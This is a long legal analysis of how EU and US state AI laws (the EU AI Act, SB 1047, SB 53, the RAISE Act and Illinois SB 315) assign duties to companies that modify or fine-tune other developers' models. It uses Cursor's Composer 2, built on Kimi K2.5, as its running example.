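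This can be true only of Cursor's part of the training. Moonshot trained the base model on ordinary text and images, and advertises it for building financial models in spreadsheets and writing 10,000-word papers. Its report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), presents the model as a step towards "general agentic intelligence". Training on code may have weakened these abilities, but there is no reason to assume it removed them. Cursor's published evaluations are mostly about software work, so they don't show whether Composer 2 can still do taxes.

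Software work is also broad. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model answers questions, writes plans, searches the web, runs commands and monitors long jobs, whereas a speech transcriber does one thing with one kind of input. Composer 2 is therefore probably a general-purpose model, though a regulator could reasonably want to test it on other tasks before saying so.

The one-third rule and the 10^25 presumption apply only to general-purpose models, so if Composer 2 isn't one, Cursor has no duties as a model provider, however much compute it used. A modifier could then avoid those duties by making a model narrower, even while making it much stronger. That would be an odd result for software, since a model that is very good at programming may also be good at finding ways to break into computers.

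### What Cursor would owe in the EU

The duties arise only if Cursor placed the model on the EU market, which it can do without selling the weights. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, a provider that builds its own model into its own product and makes that product available in the EU has also placed the model on the market. Cursor offers Composer 2 inside its editor and, according to the House committees, has more than a million daily users and 50,000 business customers. At least some of them are very likely in the EU, and a single paying customer there would probably be enough.

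Cursor released Composer 2 after August 2025, so it can't use the longer deadline for older models and would have had to comply from the day of release. The open-source exemption doesn't apply either, because Cursor doesn't publish the weights.

Even as the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model, Cursor would have to document its continued pretraining and reinforcement learning and summarise the data it used. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* already covers the training method and hardware in detail, but its main text describes the pretraining data only as a "large code-dominated data mix" and gives no compute total.

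If the estimate that exceeds 10^25 FLOP is right, Cursor would also have all the duties of the systemic-risk class. The evaluations in the report's main text cover code quality, cost, instruction-following and how the model handles interruptions. A systemic-risk evaluation would have to cover abilities such as finding and exploiting security flaws. Cursor couldn't build on an earlier assessment by Moonshot, because a base model below the threshold doesn't need one.

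Cursor could contest the classification by arguing that Composer 2 isn't among the most advanced models, but its own publicity would count against it. The company marketed "frontier-level coding intelligence" and published a CursorBench score above Claude Opus 4.6's (58.2) and just below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). A better argument would be that these scores show strength only in coding.

### What Moonshot still owes

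Moonshot remains the provider of Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's modification gives Moonshot no new duties. It has placed no condition on the model that excludes the EU, so Cursor does not become the provider of the unmodified base model.

If K2.5 is below 10^25 FLOP and its licence counts as free and open-source, Moonshot must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that rates how open models are, lists published weights, a technical report and a model card in its entry *Kimi K2.5* (2026), but nothing under training data. This suggests that a summary isn't easy to find, though Moonshot may have published one.

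Moonshot's training data is also in dispute. The House committees cite disclosures by American AI companies accusing Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models. The three allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Cursor's summary would have to cover only the data Cursor itself used. If the accusation is true, only Moonshot has to account for the copied material, and customers of companies such as Cursor have no obvious way to learn about it.

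### What the licence required

Moonshot released K2.5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model, but added one condition. According to a quotation in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface. The condition also applies to products built on modified versions. Willison (2026) recounts in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot had introduced the same kind of clause with Kimi K2 in July 2025.

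Cursor had about a million daily users, so it was probably far below the user limit. It would have reached the revenue limit if each of those users brought in an average of $20 a month. But this doesn't establish a breach. The Decoder reports that Cursor's commercial licence ran through Fireworks, the company that hosts the model for it, and a separate agreement of that kind could have waived the display condition.

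Users would have learned from the condition what they were running, but it exists for Moonshot's benefit, and Moonshot can waive it. It also doesn't apply to smaller companies. It is arguable whether a licence with this extra condition still counts as free and open-source under the AI Act. Many open licences require credit to the author, but this condition applies only to successful products.

### Undisclosed bases and enforcement

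Hiding the base model doesn't directly exempt a modifier from EU duties. A company that presents a model as its own looks like the provider of the whole model, and might be asked for more documentation than it would have to provide as a modifier. But the division of duties stops working when the base is hidden, because Cursor's documentation is supposed to supplement Moonshot's, and a customer who doesn't know about Moonshot can't read the two together. If someone found a security flaw or a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, companies using Composer 2 wouldn't know that it might affect them.

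Outsiders learned of the base model because Cursor failed to rename an identifier, and they learned the compute share because an employee volunteered it. They could not have learned either fact from the product itself. The AI Office can now demand both, but it first needs a reason to ask, and a modifier that has used very little compute and keeps quiet may never give it one.

In the United States, the pressure for disclosure came from Congress and was about national security. In April 2026 the two House committees asked Anysphere why it had chosen Kimi K2.5, and requested its internal discussions about whether to reveal the choice and any tests it had run for backdoors. They published their findings on 20 November. Anysphere had told them that it "plans to explore phasing out PRC-developed open-weight models because of geopolitical risk" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). Constantin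 (2026) points out in *Cursor may drop Chinese AI models as India’s Sarvam starts selling them* that this was an exploratory plan with no decision or timetable.

The committees also found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one of them in an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. If that customisation was ordinary fine-tuning, it will have used far less than a third of the original compute. Airbnb would then have no duties as a model provider under the EU indicator, despite the assistant's reach.

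Cursor may soon stop being a modifier. When it released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceX and xAI, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. The developers of that successor would owe the full set of duties themselves, rather than sharing them with Moonshot.

According to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*, the Trump administration is considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a rule would have covered Composer 2, but it would not require companies to disclose an American or European base model.

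## California's SB 1047 and its rule for derivatives

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The EU guidelines set out when a modifier becomes a provider, and otherwise mostly do not address the modified model. SB 1047 would have gone further by giving the original developer duties for copies that other people changed, as long as the changes fell below a threshold. The bill called these copies "covered model derivatives".

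### From every derivative to the larger fine-tunes

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, from 7 February to 3 September. The early versions defined a derivative as any modified or unmodified copy of a model, or a combination of a model with other software. They excluded only models trained entirely independently. The main safety duties applied to developers of models that were not derivatives, so a modifier could have retrained an entire model without taking on those duties.

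The bill required the original developer to plan for how others might modify its model. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, a model was treated as having a dangerous ability even if that ability appeared only after fine-tuning.

The 5 June version of the bill was the first to make modifiers responsible for large modifications. A fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. This threshold was relative, like the EU's one-third rule, which the Commission published a year later. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi called the change "The Big Fix". He also pointed out that the original developer had to give fine-tuners enough information to know whether they had exceeded the threshold. EU law does not clearly require this.

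The 25% test lasted about two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed a fixed compute threshold instead. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and become its developer. A state agency could have changed the threshold starting in 2027. The bill's 3 July text has the same rule and no cost test.

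Wiener added the cost test in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains the test from the perspective of the bill's sponsors. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute for fine-tuning would have no obligations, and no agency could lower that figure. The compute threshold stayed at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier now had to meet both thresholds to count as a developer.

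### The final definitions

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined two kinds of "covered model". The first was a model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer was to calculate this cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The second was a model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

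SB 1047 defined "fine-tuning" as "adjusting the model weights" of a covered model or derivative "by exposing it to additional data". This wording is broad enough to cover both Cursor's continued pretraining and training on a few thousand discharge letters. It is less clear whether it covers reinforcement learning, in which much of the data is the model's own trial answers.

A "covered model derivative" was any of four things:

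- "an unmodified copy of a covered model"
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", such as access to new tools
- a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding three times 10^25" operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million
- a copy "combined with other software"

These rules would have applied only if the original was a covered model. Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been far below the threshold, so Cursor's training would not have created a derivative under the bill. The resulting model, at an estimated total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, would not have been a covered model either.

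### Which fine-tunes were derivatives

Law firms disagreed about whether 3 × 10^25 FLOP was the minimum or the maximum for a fine-tuned derivative. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, said a derivative needed at least that much compute, worth more than $10 million. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) described the figure as a maximum. Foley & Lardner (2024) also described a maximum, but it was discussing the July text, which did not yet include a cost test.

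The bill says "not exceeding", so 3 × 10^25 is a ceiling for derivatives, and Covington's description fits new covered models instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's version follows the bill's text closely, but under it a fine-tune must cost more than $10 million to be a derivative, which oddly excludes cheaper fine-tunes.

Read literally, the two tests sort fine-tunes of a covered model like this:

| Compute used for fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
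|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Neither | Derivative |
| Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Neither | New covered model |

(At exactly 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost above $10 million, a model would have been both, which was probably an oversight.)

A fine-tune that met only the cost test was therefore a derivative. One that met only the compute test was neither a derivative nor a covered model, because it used too much compute for the first category and cost too little for the second. Nearly all fine-tunes meet neither test, which left a much bigger gap. The derivative rule would not have covered a model whose refusals someone had removed for $200, but it would have covered one that a company had spent $20 million modifying.

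Probably nobody wanted this result. The July text had no cost clause, so every fine-tune below the compute threshold was a derivative. In August the drafters seem to have added the same cost clause to both definitions. The clause makes sense in the definition of a covered model, where compute and cost are both minimums, but not in the definition of a derivative, where the compute threshold is a maximum.

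Supporters read the bill differently. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrote that for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, responsibility would "rest on the original model", presumably meaning its developer.

A court would probably have treated cheap fine-tunes as derivatives. It could have read "the cost of which" as describing the ceiling rather than the fine-tuning itself, so that a derivative is any copy whose fine-tuning stays below an amount of compute worth over $10 million. But the same phrase in the neighbouring definition plainly refers to the compute that the fine-tuner used. The act's purpose provides a better argument. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy in a database of AI laws, includes a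 closing instruction that courts read the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". A developer facing a large penalty would still have had a real textual defence.

Even if that defence succeeded, the original developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tunes. Its testing procedure for the covered model had to address "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. Many fine-tuned copies would also have counted as derivatives because they were "combined with other software", as models in products nearly always are.

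### Several fine-tuners in a row

Calvin writes that fine-tuners would have obligations only if they did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. This would have protected people who started from an open-weight model that somebody else had already fine-tuned by an unknown amount. He expected ordinary legal principles to deal with companies that deliberately split a run between them.

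The bill had the same kind of gap as the EU rule when companies acted independently. Suppose three unconnected companies fine-tune a covered model in turn, each using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. None of them is a developer under the bill. But the final copy has had 6 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning in total, so the original developer could argue that it is no longer a derivative. Others could reply that each round should count separately, and the bill's text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

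### What the thresholds cost

Both tests had to be met, so it matters which was harder to meet. A rough estimate needs a chip, a speed and a price. NVIDIA's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If a company gets 40% of that, one chip performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour:

3 × 10^25 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 21 million chip-hours

At an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 an hour, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $42 million to $83 million. A modifier would have passed $10 million much earlier, between 3.6 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the compute test was the one that mattered in 2024.

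These prices are illustrative, and large cloud companies often charged more. The conclusion would change only if the price fell to about $0.48 an hour or chips became correspondingly faster. The bill's own figures support the same conclusion. It paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, and at that rate 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million.

"$10 million" is a misleading summary of the rule because there was also a compute threshold. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi writes that the bill concerned people who fine-tune an expensive model with $10 million or more of compute. But a company that spent $30 million and used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have had no duties as a developer, because it fell below the compute threshold. The cost test was meant for later, when compute would be cheaper and the agency might have lowered that threshold.

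By this estimate, the drafting problem was also large. Read literally, the bill would have counted a fine-tuned model as a derivative in 2024 only if its fine-tuning used between roughly 5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which excludes practically every fine-tune on Hugging Face.

### A fixed amount compared with a share of the original

A fixed threshold and a relative one can agree for one model and be far apart for another:

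| Original model (FLOP) | June draft (25%) | Final bill | Final bill as a share of the original | EU one-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 6% | 1.7 × 10^26 |

For a model just over the 10^26 line, all three tests give nearly the same result. For a model trained with five times that compute, a modifier would have become a developer under SB 1047 at less than a fifth of the compute that the EU indicator requires. At the prices above, reaching the threshold would cost about $42–83 million under SB 1047 and $230–460 million under the EU indicator.

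The fixed amount was easier to apply, because a modifier needed to know only its own compute and whether the original was a covered model. This would mostly have avoided the EU's problem of secret compute figures. But as models grew, a proportionally smaller change would have ended the original developer's responsibility. It is doubtful that 6% more training makes a new model, although the agency could have raised the amount every year.

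Anyone who crossed both thresholds would have owed the full set of duties, starting before the fine-tuning began. The original developer's duties over derivatives would not have covered the resulting model, because it would no longer have counted as a derivative. But the original developer would still have had to consider in its testing whether someone could use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

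### What the original developer owed

SB 1047 separated derivatives in general from derivatives "controlled by the developer", and the difference was very important for open weights.

Under the bill, the original developer had to take reasonable care with respect to all derivatives. Before training, it had to write a safety and security protocol that included a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against critical harm from the model and its derivatives, and to make it possible to trace their actions and the resulting harm back to them. It couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk remained that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

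The duties that need continuing access to a model applied only to copies the developer controlled. The developer had to protect those copies from theft and unsafe modification, report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and be able to carry out a full shutdown.

The shutdown duty alarmed many people because it seemed to require a developer of open weights to have a remote switch on everyone's copy. The July wording gave some basis for this concern. For derivatives, it limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, but it listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final text changed this to "a covered model controlled by a developer". According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, the duty did not cover released weights on other people's computers.

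In the hospital example, suppose Company A's open-weight model is a covered model. Company B, which fine-tunes it on discharge letters for a few hundred dollars, has no obligations under the bill. A doesn't have to monitor B or be able to switch off B's assistant. But before publishing the weights, A should have tested whether this sort of fine-tuning would make the model help with a nerve agent, and should have withheld the weights if the risk was unreasonable.

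### What counted as critical harm

SB 1047 set a high threshold for "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would have committed certain serious crimes. Finally, it included other comparably grave harms to public safety. The bill did not cover a modified model that defamed someone or gave bad medical advice, unless the consequences were enormous.

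The developer also had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm by creating, storing, using or releasing the model or a derivative. The bill didn't define "materially enabled." Calvin says that if a bad actor modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer hasn't materially enabled the harm. According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would likely ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's act.

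That question gets difficult when several open-weight models have similar abilities. An attacker who used A's model might have managed equally well with a rival's. A could then argue that its release made no difference, and the rival could argue the same if the attacker had used its model instead. Neither explanation deals with this case, which is exactly when an open-weight developer would want to know its position.

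SB 1047 also didn't count a harm if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or derivative. The August amendments narrowed this exclusion by adding the ordinary-person standard. Calvin gives the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. Each paper may be public, but an ordinary person couldn't combine them into those instructions, so the harm would count.

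### When the Attorney General could seek penalties

California's Attorney General would have enforced these duties in civil court. A breach of the safety duties would have carried a civil penalty only if it caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, so a developer could not have been fined merely for skipping its tests.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the covered model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. At the prices assumed above, a first penalty could have reached $14 million to $28 million for a model of 10^26 FLOP, and $69 million to $139 million for one of 5 × 10^26. This maximum depended on the size of the original training run, regardless of how much a modifier had spent or how severe the harm was. Courts could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages.

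The final text of SB 1047 did not require the Attorney General to wait for a catastrophe before seeking an injunction (a court order to do or stop something), although Consumer Watchdog described the amended bill that way. In Calvin's account, which is closer to the text, courts grant injunctions against a threat of irreparable injury, so the Attorney General could in principle have acted in time to prevent that injury.

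The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability to someone else in exchange for access to the model. A could still have written a licence that forbade B to remove safeguards, but not one that made B pay A's penalties. The bill would also have left other law in place, including ordinary negligence law.

### The case against answering for strangers

The organised opposition included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. On derivatives, the most forceful objections came from researchers who wanted open weights to remain available. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared AI models to electric motors in a June 2024 letter in his newsletter *The Batch*. He argued that the same motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that a maker liable for every harmful use would stop making motors or make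 them too weak to be useful. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected in *Fortune* that August that the bill would hold the original developer liable alongside the person who misused the model, even though no developer can predict every use.

The motor comparison overstates what the final bill did, since it did not make developers liable for every harmful use. A stronger objection that fits the text is that fine-tuning can remove refusals from copies the developer can't recall. For a sufficiently capable model, there may therefore be no "appropriate safeguard" that survives release, and nobody could say in 2024 what reasonable care required in that case. A cautious legal department would advise keeping the weights private, which would leave modifiers like B without access to them.

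Supporters replied that the burden was smaller than it sounded. The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous", since they applied only to models costing over $100 million to train and resembled what large developers already claimed to do. It assured open-source developers that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The *Section-By-Section Summary* added that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care and could hold them liable if they didn't.

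These replies work against the fears about start-ups and remote shutdown, but less well against the point about safeguards that don't survive release. If reasonable care sometimes means not publishing the weights, then the bill would have prevented some open releases, which its supporters could have defended explicitly. After testing a model, the developer chooses whether to publish its weights, and that is the last moment at which anyone can prevent a modification that leads to mass casualties. Ng's motor maker is in a different position, because one motor can't do that much damage. The disagreement is about how likely such a modification is, and in 2024 neither side had much evidence.

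### What the amendments conceded

Wiener's most concrete answer to the critics was to change the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) describes the August amendments as an attempt to make it more palatable to the industry. Several of them affected derivatives directly:

| Subject | 3 July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
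| Standard for the developer | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Link to the harm | Mostly "caused or enabled" | Mostly "caused or materially enabled" |
| Modifier becomes a developer | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
| Shutdown of the covered model | No express limit to controlled copies | Only copies the developer controls |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably helped developers of open weights the most. Under the earlier standard, they had to vouch for a result, although the July text specified that this didn't mean certainty. Reasonable care is about conduct, so a developer that tested seriously but failed to anticipate a clever modification would have had a defence. Under the final text, courts would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how well the developer had followed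 it, and how the developer compared with others that made similarly powerful models.

Wiener kept the central rule. Fine-tuners below the thresholds still had no obligations, and the original developer was still meant to answer for derivatives. The cost test protected small fine-tuners more firmly, which made it clearer that only the original developer would answer for their models.

### The veto

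The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and compute, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open weights.

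Newsom's first objection is also relevant to modified models, though he didn't say so. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not have been a covered model, so its copies would not have been derivatives. Its developer would have had no duty to test what fine-tuning could do to it. Neither would a modifier who turned it into a specialised tool for finding security flaws, unless the extra training was large enough to make the result a covered model.

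## SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315: whose compute counts

On 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect the same day, but some of its main duties start a year later.

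The three laws are much milder than SB 1047. They require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but they don't forbid releasing a dangerous model. They also have no equivalent of SB 1047's "covered model derivative", so the original developer doesn't automatically answer for copies that other people change. A modifier has duties only if it is itself a "frontier developer", and the definition of that term leaves unclear whether a modifier must count the original developer's compute as well as its own.

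### Two definitions in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. The total includes operations from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

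A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to, provided that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the specifications for a frontier model.

The first definition counts the compute from every stage of training, while the second counts the compute one person used. On an *own-compute* reading, a modifier counts only the operations it ran itself. On a *total-compute* reading, it also counts the original training run, because that run is part of the specifications the modifier has to meet.

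### Three cases

Suppose Company A trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Company B uses another 10^19 FLOP to fine-tune it on discharge letters. A is a frontier developer on either reading. On the own-compute reading, B falls short of the 10^26 threshold by a factor of ten million and has no duties. On the total-compute reading, A's compute counts toward B's model, so B is a frontier developer too, as is anyone else who fine-tunes A's model, however little compute they use.

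Suppose A used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and B adds 5 × 10^25. The resulting model is a frontier model, because the total is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A isn't a frontier developer, because its own model was below the threshold. On the own-compute reading, B isn't one either, so nobody has any duties for the frontier model. On the total-compute reading, B has those duties. If A had carried out both stages itself, it would have been a frontier developer. Under the EU's one-third rule, B would be a provider, since it used 63% as much compute as A.

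In the last case, B adds 2 × 10^26 FLOP to a base model that took 5 × 10^25 to train. B's own training exceeds the threshold, so B is a frontier developer on both readings, and A is not.

| Original model (FLOP) | Added by the modifier (FLOP) | Is the original developer a frontier developer? | Is the modifier, on own compute? | Is the modifier, on total compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^19 | Yes | No | Yes |
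| 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, the own-compute reading would let two unconnected companies together put almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP into a model without either becoming a frontier developer. A longer chain of companies could put in more.

### Which reading is more likely

The own-compute reading fits the words "the person has used" better, and it also fits other parts of the act. In its findings, the California Legislature mentions the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The act also calls for California's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that the term covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which would not describe a student with a fine-tuned copy.

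A reasonable counterargument is that the compute condition determines only when duties begin, not whose operations count. A company that has just begun a training run hasn't yet used 10^26 operations, so the definition has to include operations it intends to use, and the condition may exist only for that purpose. Under the act, courts should also read its provisions liberally to further its purposes, and leaving a frontier model without a responsible developer would do little to further them.

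The own-compute reading is probably right, mainly because the alternative would turn everyone who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model into a frontier developer. A court could avoid both odd results by requiring a modifier to contribute a minimum amount of compute, but the court would have to invent that figure.

The own-compute reading is also easier to apply, because B needs to know only its own compute. Under the total-compute reading, B would also need A's figure, and SB 53 neither requires A to disclose it nor provides a fallback like the European Commission's.

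### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same two definitions as California's SB 53, including the words "the person has used". But New York also defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Illinois has the same wording, while SB 53 leaves the term undefined. If the two companies in the second case had planned the training together, New York and Illinois could treat them as one frontier developer and add up their compute. The definition wouldn't cover them if B had simply downloaded A's model.

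The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier developer as a person who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely tracks the California and New York definitions. It generally does, but it omits the words "the person has used", so a modifier in the second case would have a weaker argument in Illinois than in California. The modifier could still argue that "using computing power" describes its own training, not the model's whole history.

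According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models isn't a frontier developer in New York. On that reading, B isn't a frontier developer if it only adds prompts, search tools or an interface and leaves the weights unchanged. The reading doesn't settle B's status if it also fine-tunes the model.

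National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, recommends that companies record their classification and their assumptions about compute in a memorandum. A modifier near the threshold would benefit from also recording which reading of the threshold it relied on.

### The revenue test for large developers

All three laws reserve their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue of affiliates (companies under common control) counts towards the total.

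A modifier therefore takes on the main duties only if it meets both the compute and revenue thresholds. At the chip prices assumed above for SB 1047, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million to $280 million. A bank that fine-tunes a model for its call centre may have enough revenue, but it will use far less compute. A start-up might spend $200 million of its investors' money retraining an open-weight model and still have too little revenue.

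The start-up would be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish a basic transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large developer has to publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. In Illinois, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

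The main civil penalties also apply only to large developers. If the start-up ignored its duties, the state Attorney General could not seek those penalties, so the duties would be hard to enforce.

A change of ownership can affect whether a modifier counts as a large developer. Because SpaceX bought Cursor, SpaceX's revenue would count in deciding whether Cursor is one. This makes no difference for Composer 2, whose estimated compute is below the threshold on either reading.

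A company that is a frontier developer because of one model can also modify another company's model. All three laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before deploying "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and none explicitly requires the developer to have trained the existing model. A large laboratory that adapted a rival's open-weight frontier model might therefore have to report on the modified version, even if the changes took very little compute. The laws don't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description.

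### What the original developer must do about later changes

SB 1047 would have made the original developer test what fine-tuning could do to its model. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar requirement. According to Mondaq's guide *New York's RAISE Act: What Frontier Model Developers Need To Know*, the developer's testing procedures had to address modification, combination with other software and use of the model to create another frontier model. The amended act and the California and Illinois laws have no such list.

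The original developer still has an indirect duty to consider modification. In all three laws, "deploying" a frontier model includes making it available to others to modify, so publishing the weights is a deployment. "Catastrophic risk" includes foreseeable risks that a deployment will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. If A publishes weights, it can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals. A large developer that assessed only the version that refuses would arguably leave out a risk its framework should address.

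This is much weaker than a duty to run particular tests. In California, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" risk thresholds, mitigations and outside testing, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Both states let the developer choose the thresholds. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a compliant framework or breaks the one it published, but would find it harder to act against a developer that described a modest testing programme and followed it.

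After release, A has few duties concerning B's copy. It doesn't have to monitor what B does, and its framework only has to cover the security of *unreleased* weights. A must report incidents involving its frontier models, including unauthorised modification of the weights that results in death or bodily injury, but an open licence authorises most modifications. A catastrophe would count as an incident whether or not the modification was authorised, though A could argue that B's altered copy was no longer one of its models.

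A doesn't have to help B either. A's public transparency report must list any general restrictions on using the model, so B can learn from it that the licence forbids removing safeguards. The report doesn't have to include training compute or training data, and the laws give modifiers no right to ask for more.

### The distillation clause that New York dropped

The first version of RAISE would also have covered some models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). *New York's RAISE Act: New Compliance Requirements For Frontier AI Developers*, a Mondaq guide from before the amendments, gives the original definition. A model counted as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. A smaller model also counted if its developer distilled it from a frontier model, gave it similar or equivalent capabilities, and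 spent more than $5 million on compute.

The clause was evidently meant for models that gain frontier abilities without frontier-scale training. At the prices assumed above, $5 million buys 1.8 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2% to 4% of the main threshold.

Even so, the clause would have applied to few companies. The duties fell only on a "large developer", meaning one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million distillation would have been exempt. The clause would mostly have applied to big laboratories that sell small versions of their own models or copy a competitor's.

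The distillation clause in the 2025 RAISE Act did not survive amendment. The New York State Senate's amending bill, S. 8828, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with a new article whose definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation. Mondaq's guide for frontier model developers predicted that distilled models would remain covered, but it appeared before the legislature passed the amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act follows California on which models are covered. Legislators may have dropped the distillation clause only because they replaced the whole definition.

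The rule that adds up compute is a poor substitute. It counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and someone who trains a separate small model on a larger model's outputs hasn't modified the larger model. The small model becomes a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 FLOP. In its findings, California's legislature acknowledged the wider problem that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

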